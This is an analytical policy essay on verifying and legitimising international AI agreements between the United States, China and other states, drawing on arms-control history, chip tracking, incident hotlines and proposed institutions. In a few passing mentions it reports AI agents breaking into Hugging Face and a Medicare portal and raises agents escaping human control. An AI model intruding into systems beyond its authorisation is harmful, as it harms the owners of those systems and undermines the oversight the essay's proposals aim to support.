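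Better technology can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites let each superpower count the other's missile silos. In the 1980s the two sides wanted to ban medium-range missiles, which moved around on trucks, so satellites could miss them. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The final treaty relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

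Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they examined account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they cover only three groups of negotiations, which they chose themselves. They also note that Germany and Japan abandoned the naval limits after political changes at home, so being able to detect a violation doesn't save an agreement once a government no longer wants it.

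AI seems likely to force a severe trade-off between verification and secrecy. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that a technology is harder to control when inspectors cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions apply to frontier models. The same weights can write a company's invoices and attack a rival's network, and the data centre that holds them also holds a lot of other people's confidential data.

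### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned the development and possession of biological weapons but allowed work on pathogens for medicine and protection. It had no provision for inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

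The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it opened for signature and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the programme's size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed.

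It is hard to say whether inspections would have stopped this. A laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine looks much like one that grows it for a bomb. But when British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991, they left convinced that much of the work was for weapons, despite their hosts' denials. Even a few visits in the 1970s might have made the programme harder to hide.

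States later tried to add inspections to the convention. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), American drug companies lobbied against the plan in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not detect cheating and would put its biodefence work and its companies' secrets at risk. By this account, the inspections failed both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements.

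The convention has still been useful, since few governments want to admit to having such weapons. But the United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, so for two decades its rival had weapons that it did not. A pledge to delay dangerous AI models could have the same result if one side kept it and the other only pretended to.

### Finding the data centres

An AI agreement would be easier to verify if inspectors knew where all the specialised chips were. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, tracking newly made chips and finding chips that someone has hidden. They expect finding hidden chips to become impossible before the other two parts do, as dangerous work comes to need less computing power.

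New chips are the easiest to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. If governments tracked every chip from the factory to the data centre, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement.

That first search would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the company. Using public information, it could match only 15 per cent of all the chips to specific buildings. Epoch was looking for the largest sites, so a government with spies and its own satellites should do better, but hundreds of thousands of chips or more still have no known owner.

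Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Britain's largest AI supercomputer draws half that. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3 would fit easily in an ordinary office building. Governments may be able to detect a rival training a new frontier model, but they have little chance of detecting everyone who runs an existing one.

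Some checks on a chip's location reveal very little else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method that measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The method is new but not invasive, whereas video tours of a data centre show inspectors more. The United States could try both methods on exported chips first, then offer China whichever ones work as part of an agreement.

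### Checking what the models do

Inspectors can find a data centre without knowing what is happening inside it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks this problem into smaller ones. A government that declares its work must show that its models came from the training it described, and that they pass the agreed tests. It must also show that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden ones.

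Verification is a weakest-link good because a cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to beat. If three checks would each catch 90 per cent of violations and a fourth would catch 20 per cent, a careful cheat has only a 20 per cent chance of being caught.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways of verifying compliance, each of which could in principle work without the others. Chips could record their own activity. Separate devices could monitor the data passing between chips, or measure the chips' power use. The other three methods rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. These could start fairly soon, although nobody knows how well they would work where an employee who talks to foreigners might go to prison. Cheats could probably get round the technical methods until engineers improve them considerably.

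Some current designs follow the example of the missile factory sensor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a cluster of chips and the outside world, using equipment that doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. The records would be evidence for later checks but could not alone prove that a government had followed the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests jointly watching the gates of data centres so that nobody can secretly move chips in or out. It borrows the idea from START, a nuclear arms treaty, and estimates the system could be ready in less than two years.

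According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), inspectors could visit data centres now, but visits take a lot of work and leave gaps between them. The strictest audits, which would examine hardware and monitor it continuously to try to catch active deception, aren't feasible yet.

Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about controlling known data centres because inspectors could, as a last resort, cut the power. They may be right technically, but they deliberately leave out questions of law, commerce and sovereignty. Neither China nor the United States is likely to let a foreign official control the power to computers that its economy or army depends on. An inspector who can examine every chip might also be able to steal the model running on those chips. This trade-off between verification and secrecy will be milder if governments keep their military work in separate buildings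 that the agreement doesn't cover, although those buildings are also the obvious place to cheat.

### Checking a release

Public releases are the easiest part of an agreement to check, because anyone can see when a developer opens a new service or publishes a model's weights. The United States and China could therefore agree on a waiting period before public releases without admitting inspectors.

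A shipyard took years to finish a battleship, which gave other governments time to react, but a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon. The rival government would certainly detect the release, but too late to prevent the damage, so the agreement would depend on a penalty that both governments had accepted in advance. Public tests also can't show that a developer gave its defenders a fair head start or released to the public the same model it submitted for testing.

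Deployments inside a company or with selected users are much harder to see. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's July tests only because its agents broke into Hugging Face. Baker and colleagues point out that checking public products would miss a model that a government used only for cyber attacks or disinformation.

The United States would need more access to Chinese sites than China would need to American ones, because China is more closed, whereas American newspapers, courts and former employees reveal a good deal about American developers. The superpowers had the same dispute in the Cold War, when the more open United States pressed for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them.

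An agreement could start with commitments that each side can observe for itself. For example, both could require developers to announce an open-weight release 60 days in advance and hand over test scores at the same time. Defenders would get 60 days of warning instead of the four they had with Kimi K3, and neither government would have to open its data centres to inspectors.

### The incident channel of September 2026

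The United States and China have agreed on something much smaller. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) reported that in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would create a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

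Bessent added in November that the two governments expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel would cover serious incidents involving either country's models. These plans fit the safer rows of the table above because they involve warnings, methods and perhaps scores, and don't mention access to models.

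Neither announcement defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether "incident" covered a stolen model, an AI-assisted intrusion or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line.

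These gaps would matter within hours in a real case. The Straits Times also cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how either government could show it wasn't attacking if its agents entered the other's sensitive infrastructure. Suppose an American company's agent gets into the control system of a Chinese power grid during a test. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American servers. The company may not have noticed yet, or may not have told Washington. Australia waited about three months to hear of the Medicare intrusion.

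A useful channel would therefore need domestic rules as well as rules between the two governments. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, has proposed a common definition of an incident that includes stolen model weights, autonomous cyber attacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards and significant loss of control. Companies would report such incidents within about 72 hours. The definition is a good start, but it also includes any behaviour "outside intended limits", which could cover thousands of trivial errors.

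Seventy-two hours would suit an investigation but is far too long when a power grid seems to be under attack. The governments could require a first call within an hour of learning that an agent may have entered the other country's critical infrastructure, even if the caller knows almost nothing. The caller should say which servers to block and whether the company has stopped the agent. The full report could follow three days later.

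A hotline also works only if somebody answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, its defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined the call. This can happen on any line between political leaders, because they can refuse to talk as a way of sending a message. A line between technical staff at the two countries' computer emergency teams would be better, because they could exchange internet addresses to block without waiting for a minister to decide what the call implies.

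The governments have also not said whether a warning would lead to a joint investigation, compensation or nothing at all. If admitting to an accident brings immediate sanctions, neither country will admit to one. The United States and China could agree that a prompt warning would count in the sender's favour, without promising to forgive whatever had happened.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that both leaders wanted moderate safety rules, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

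VOA reported that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the ministry's account set no limits on military systems. The Czech outlet also asked whether approving a whole operation would count as human involvement, or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike.

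Even written phrases can hide disagreement. After the leaders' meeting in Beijing in May, both governments spoke of strategic stability, but a comparison of their statements in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) found that they meant different things by it. An understanding that exists only in one minister's television interview leaves even more room for hidden disagreement.

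The idea has a precedent in the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, which makes it more ambitious and harder to define. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said China's armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents.

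Nobody has a practical way to verify this promise. From outside, a missile launched by a machine looks the same as one an officer approved after a two-second glance at a screen. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine the command systems, which both armies would be very reluctant to show each other. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise may still be worth having, because each army has its own reasons to fear a machine starting a war by mistake.

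The competition continues alongside these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The leaders' next chance to work out the details is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said around the start of the month that Xi would come, but on 4 December he said only that China would be represented in some way, according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*.

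### Whether narrow channels lead to real limits

Supporters of small steps argue that they lead to broader cooperation. GCSP's article points out that states began with practical measures on aviation, nuclear safety and disease, rather than grand treaties, and built on them. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) made a similar case for the September summit, which produced no breakthrough but set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Handling minor incidents together also teaches officials whom to call in a serious one.

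Sceptics worry that talks become a substitute for results. NIPP (2026), an American research institute critical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to tolerate violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps following an agreement long after the other side has stopped. The Soviet biological programme gives this argument some weight. A president could also point to the hotline when asked why there were no limits on releasing dangerous models.

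Cold War history partly supports both views. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests a few weeks later. But talks on freezing nuclear forces failed the following year, and the two countries did not agree on serious limits on missiles until 1972. If Coe and Vaynman are right, satellites made those limits possible by letting each government count the other's missiles. Better communication may have helped, but it could not replace verification.

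NIPP's objection applies less well to an incident channel than to a treaty. The channel doesn't limit anyone's models, so the United States gives up nothing by joining it, and there is little for China to violate. The remaining danger is that officials keep quiet about a hostile intrusion to keep the dialogue going. Governments can reduce that danger by publishing technical warnings about attacks, whoever is responsible, as the Five Eyes agencies already do.

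The larger obstacle to real limits may be that US policymakers don't know when they would feel safe enough to accept them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. She argues that the fear of losing to China persists even though tests have repeatedly found Chinese models behind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

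I think the channel is worth having anyway, because it requires little of either government and could prevent an accident from looking like an attack. It probably won't lead to limits on its own. The two governments could make limits more likely by using the dialogue to test verification methods where failure would do no harm, such as on a small cluster of older chips in each country that holds no secrets. Engineers from each side could try to cheat while the other side's engineers tried to catch them. If the methods worked, negotiators would know how much each side needs to see.

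## Who may decide for whom: legitimacy and consent

Suppose the verification methods work, and the United States and China agree to hold back each new frontier model for eight months. The rule would affect the other 191 members of the United Nations, though they never voted on it. The delay might make a Kenyan hospital safer, but a Kenyan software company that needed the model to repair its code would have to wait. Kenya's government could only complain to the United States and China, which would have no obligation to it.

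A decision is legitimate when the people it affects have good reason to accept it as rightful, even if they dislike it. International bodies especially need this acceptance because they can't force a state to obey.

### Three tests of legitimacy

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. People may accept a decision because they took part in making it, or because it serves them well. Vivien Schmidt, who studies the European Union, added a third source, the quality of the process in between, which includes whether officials work openly and competently and answer for what they do. A rule on frontier AI can therefore be judged by whether those affected had a say, whether the procedure was fair and open, and whether the result protects them.

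Schmidt argued that a strong say in decisions can partly make up for poor results, and that good results can partly make up for a weak say. A good procedure can't make up for a weak say or poor results, but a corrupt or secretive one casts doubt on both the say people had and the results.

Anthropic's work on wolfSSL protected hospitals that had no say in it, and few of them would object. But acceptance that depends only on results is fragile, as Glasswing's foreign partners found in June 2026. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) argue that even secure access would not be enough for Sweden, because a country also needs a say in how developers train models, who oversees them and how fast the work proceeds.

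A government that had no say in a rule may adopt it and then not apply it. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, several East Asian governments adopted Western banking standards under outside pressure but often followed them only on paper. The political economist Andrew Walter called this "mock compliance" and blamed it mainly on the cost to local firms and on how little outsiders could see of what was happening, so the lack of a say explains only part of it. All three conditions could apply to a country that has to stop its developers from publishing open weights.

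Secret negotiations can prevent a treaty from being ratified. Governments negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement largely in secret, and the public learned of early drafts through leaks. The EU and most of its members signed it in January 2012. After street protests in several countries, the European Parliament rejected it that July by 478 votes to 39. Some protesters feared clauses that negotiators had already removed, but by then few people believed the officials who told them so.

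Countries also share less information when the defences built from it don't protect them. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia didn't expect to be able to afford it. Governments took until 2011 to agree on a framework under which manufacturers that use the samples give something back, such as a share of their vaccines. A country that reports an intrusion by an AI agent and then gets the repair after everyone else may also stop sharing information.

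### Coalitions of allies

Zelikow and colleagues want the United States and its partners to build a defensive coalition that would work out what hostile users could do with the most advanced models and develop countermeasures. They would admit only countries that are "ready, willing, and able". A larger circle of technology suppliers and safety institutes would surround this small core. The coalition would also serve the rest of the world, which would remain outside both groups.

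Secrecy is the best reason to keep the core small. The work may combine classified data with dangerous experiments, and each new member is another possible source of leaks. If each member had a 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one would be about 10 per cent with five members and 64 per cent with fifty.

Countries in the outer circle receive a service they have no control over. If the coalition never studies the payment system that most Kenyans use, Kenyans can't vote to change its priorities. Even the allies would depend on American judgement, because the United States would be formally responsible for the authoritative assessment of threats. Zelikow and colleagues say that evaluators should measure risks and benefits but leave democratic government to strike the balance between them. This principle is sound within one country, but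 it doesn't give people in other countries a say, because they can't vote in American elections.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in partnership with companies. He argues that this would be more legitimate than leaving the work to a few technology giants or one state, and that countries unable to pay for a frontier model alone could afford to take part. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and later absorb the remaining projects, and agreements with adversaries would follow.

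The partnership's claim to legitimacy is convincing only in comparison with a single company's, because ten governments that share control of a model answer to more people than one company does. But if their project absorbs its competitors, every outsider will have one supplier instead of several. China would also be invited to talk only after the partnership had built its lead, so Beijing would probably see a project meant to be peaceful as a bid for dominance.

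Belfield also proposes an international agency open to a much wider membership. It would spread the benefits of AI, write safety rules and check that national regulators enforced them. Under a separate agreement on chips, states that ignored the agency's rules could not import the most advanced ones. It helps that few companies make the necessary equipment. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under comparable controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

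The plan could work well against a medium-sized country that wants to train a dangerous model. It is less of a threat to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. It also assumes that capability will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if better training methods made smaller clusters sufficient.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

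Belfield's chip agreement borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The NPT openly treats states unequally. It recognises five nuclear powers, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty promises these states peaceful nuclear technology, and all members commit to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

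Judged by the number of countries with nuclear weapons, the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Other things also discouraged countries from building bombs, including American protection of allies such as Japan and West Germany, so the treaty explains only part of this result.

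Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty complain that the nuclear powers never disarmed in return for other states' renouncing nuclear weapons. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through cuts by the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The nuclear powers cite these cuts and point out that the treaty sets no date for disarmament. But the remaining arsenals could still destroy any country, and their owners are modernising them. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must both begin and conclude disarmament negotiations. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear power took part.

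This resentment has practical consequences. Brazil has refused a stricter form of IAEA inspection, saying it will not accept new duties until the nuclear powers make progress on theirs. Brazil also has a self-interested reason to refuse, because it wants to protect its uranium technology from inspectors. Even so, other countries find its argument hard to answer because the nuclear powers have broken their promise.

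The timing of the bargain explains some of this. Suppose an AI treaty asks a country without frontier developers to ban the publication of powerful open-weight models, which costs it 10 a year. In return it gets access to defensive models, worth 6, and a promise that the producer states will limit their own most dangerous releases, worth 8 if they keep it. With p as the chance that they do, the country gains by joining if:

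6 + 8p ≥ 10

The country should therefore join only if it thinks the promise has at least an even chance of being kept. It gets access at once and can easily check it, but must take the producers' restraint on trust. If it later puts the chance at only one in four, its yearly gain is 8 against a cost of 10, and it will want to leave or stop enforcing the ban.

The NPT's initial 25-year term gave members a way to apply pressure without leaving, because in 1995 they had to decide whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely, alongside a commitment to complete a nuclear test ban by 1996. States completed the text, but the ban has still not taken effect, partly because the United States and China signed it and never ratified it. An AI treaty should instead expire every few years unless members without frontier developers vote to renew it, so that the producer states have to keep giving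 those members reason to maintain their renunciation.

The NPT's fixed list of nuclear powers would be a poor template for an AI treaty. India tested a bomb in 1974, too late to join as a nuclear power, and has stayed outside ever since. A treaty that named the United States and China as the only permitted frontier states would give France, Japan and India the same reason to stay out. A better treaty would let any country develop frontier models if it accepted the same tests and inspections as the producer states.

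### A coalition against the technology itself

A ban that applied to everyone would remove the inequality. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until someone can build it safely. The United States and China would probably lead the ban. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) contrasts this with non-proliferation, which tries to keep a technology away from rogue states and terrorists. MIRI's ban would also bind superpowers and large companies, and it would stop research that would teach anyone how to build superintelligence.

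MIRI cites wartime alliances as evidence that rivals can cooperate this closely. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side against the Islamic State in Iraq. Governments also accept enormous costs when they feel threatened enough. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States spent more than 40 per cent of its annual output on the war. If superintelligence could destroy two rival countries, their rivalry would be a poor reason for either to build it.

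Those allies, however, all believed their enemy was real. MIRI accepts that critics could call the AI threat unclear, not really external, or impossible to defeat, and it expects the danger to become clearer. It finds it plausible that one of the two great powers will be fairly convinced, the other will be doubtful enough to hesitate, and the remaining states will range from supportive to hostile. MIRI doesn't think deterrence would stop everyone, so the coalition would have to make unsafe development impossible. A government that considered the danger imaginary would see two great powers using force or sanctions to deny it a valuable technology, possibly for decades.

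Such a halt would also need a fair way to end. MIRI cites the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, where 44 countries designed a postwar financial system before the war ended. It is a useful precedent, although Britain and the United States had written most of the plan before the others arrived. States that joined a halt would want to know at the start who could lift it and on what evidence. Otherwise, the two leading members could resume work whenever it suited them while enforcing the ban on everyone else.

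### The Call for Control

The alternative is to invite every state from the beginning. On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN's headquarters in New York, as WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported. It makes three requests:

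- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

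On the day of the launch, the President of Finland listed 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Eleven of the countries are European, not counting Türkiye, and none is in Latin America. Others could still sign. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

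The wording is cautious. Governments are to "explore" an institution, with no deadline and no definition of the capability levels that would bring them together. An earlier appeal, *red lines*, had urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. The softer language probably helped to attract 20 countries, but it commits them to little.

Only a universal institution gives every affected country a seat. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues that governments may be unable to keep their citizens safe unless they cooperate, because misuse and loss of control can cross borders. It also argues that markets and national policies will not share AI's benefits fairly. The Elders, a group of former leaders, want safety to also cover AI's social, political and economic effects, and they see an essential role for the UN. A poor country might care more about those effects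 than about an AI agent escaping human control, and it is more likely to raise them in a body where it can vote.

However, a body of 193 states may agree on very little. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) warn in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that UN negotiations by consensus tend towards the lowest common denominator. If the institution needed the Security Council to enforce its rules, the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

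Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA partly solves the problem of making decisions among many countries. Every member has a vote in its General Conference, but a board of 35 does most of the work, and some of the board's seats go to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. This gives powerful states a reason to take part without letting them decide everything.

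| Design | Members | Main powers | Test it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive coalition (Zelikow and colleagues) | Selected allies | Assess threats, develop countermeasures | Open procedure, because much of the work is secret |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The United States, allies and companies | Train frontier models | A say for those affected, since rivals and most poor countries are outside |
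| International agency (Belfield) | Potentially most states | Write and check safety rules, with chip imports as the incentive | Fair procedure, if chip suppliers escape the penalties |
| Coalition for a halt (MIRI) | Led by the United States and China | Stop dangerous development everywhere | A say, for states that doubt the danger |
| UN institution (the Call for Control) | All UN members | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Protection, if producer states ignore it |

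Governments can combine a small coalition with a wider body. The coalition could study dangerous capabilities in secret, while the wider body decided matters that affect everyone, such as how long to delay a release or the order in which countries get defensive access.

The fund that helps poorer countries comply with the Montreal Protocol shows how the wider body could vote. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on its committee. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority in each group. An AI body could require separate majorities of producer and dependent states. If there were only two producer states, each would have a veto, but they could not impose a rule on everyone else.

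### Why Washington and Beijing hold back

President Trump rejected an international body to govern AI before its form was decided. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). He has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold America back in its race with China. He also called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people must manage carefully. His government prefers to let companies regulate themselves, according to Journal du Net's *Donald Trump rejette toute réglementation mondialiste de l'IA* (2026).

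His government does accept coalitions that it leads. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this declaration and the Call for Control, so they evidently don't think they have to choose between an American-led coalition and a universal institution.

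Trump's side has a serious argument about consent. American voters can remove a president whose AI policy they dislike, but they can't remove the board of an international agency. A binding rule might also be wrong. Suppose every country had to regulate models by the computing power used to train them, and researchers then found a way to get the same capability from a tenth as much. National governments could correct their own laws at different speeds and learn from one another, but under a treaty they would have to keep the mistaken rule until the members agreed to amend it.

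This argument works best for rules whose effects stay within one country. Australians could not vote out the managers of the company whose agent entered their Medicare portal, or the American officials who might have regulated it. If one country's decisions can harm people elsewhere, leaving those decisions to its own voters gives many of the people affected no say.

China's position is harder to summarise. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide and for the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* presented this as a rejection of slowing down. However, in the remarks it quotes, the spokesman asked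 for open and inclusive development and did not say whether China would accept a limit that applied equally to everyone.

The chip restrictions seem to have been the larger grievance. The Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricted China's access to computing power, a question nobody in Washington has answered well. A country that is behind and can't buy the best chips has reason to suspect that a slowdown would keep it behind permanently.

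In 2025 President Xi Jinping proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would set global rules and make AI a public good for the international community, and Chinese officials have suggested Shanghai for its headquarters, Liberal.gr reported. He proposed it at a summit that Trump did not attend. The plan would give developing countries a forum that American companies don't dominate, though China would presumably have considerable influence over an organisation it had designed and hosted.

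China fears that a perfectly working agreement may preserve the American lead. The United States fears that if cheating is possible, the country that cheats more easily will gain, and many Americans expect that to be China. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the United States sees no reason to accept international limits when it can regulate its own companies, and that China can't accept outsiders inspecting confidential model weights and training. Equal limits alone would therefore satisfy neither government. China would want some relief from chip controls, and the United States would want checks it trusted before granting any.

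### Who would control the regulator

Some opponents of binding rules worry less about foreign governments than about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. By December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on frontier AI. A sceptic could reasonably wonder whether the largest developers want rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow. If testing one model cost $20 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend two-fifths of it.

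Companies can also outspend the people who supervise them. Wilkinson and colleagues report that the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its testing institute £100 million for its first two years, which they say is less than a large developer spends in a week. The digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels reached $175 million by 2025, up more than half in four years. Many regulators lack the computers to test frontier models themselves and must rely on developers' own reports or voluntary access.

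Belfield would protect small companies by regulating only models trained with very large amounts of computing power. He expects these to come from the five or ten largest developers, and he would raise the threshold over time. But if the threshold keeps rising, models only a few months behind the frontier, including open-weight ones, will soon be exempt. Free or subsidised testing for small developers would do less harm to safety than exempting them.

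The risk of capture is a weak argument against having a regulator, because without binding rules the same companies decide for themselves what to release. It is a good reason to design the regulator carefully. An international regulator would need its own testers and computers, paid for by a compulsory levy whose size the companies could not influence. Hassabis's industry-funded standards body would have to meet that condition. The regulator could also disclose its meetings with developers and make senior staff wait before taking jobs with them. Members from dependent states might help, since few of those states have a large AI company to protect, although they may hesitate to offend the companies that supply their models.

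### Agreements prepared for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that binding global coordination is nearly impossible under present conditions, and that better summits won't change this. They see a better chance after a crisis, when governments may decide that doing nothing is too harmful. The financial crisis of 2007–08, for example, led to stricter rules for banks and the creation of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates oversight. A crisis doesn't guarantee good rules, and the opportunity soon passes as attention moves elsewhere, so countries should prepare agreements in advance.

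The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 supports their argument. Within five months, states had adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping each other after them. Negotiators moved so fast partly because the IAEA had published non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Governments had been unwilling to make these guidelines binding until radioactive material drifted across Europe.

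For AI, the Chatham House paper recommends draft treaties in separate parts that states could adopt quickly, with limits on unacceptable risks already agreed. Safety institutes would get formal powers to act in a crisis, under conditions that governments set beforehand and that remain subject to democratic control. Engineers would prepare ways to shut models down or distribute patches. The paper also recommends diplomatic back-channels, which the incident line between Washington and Beijing may eventually provide.

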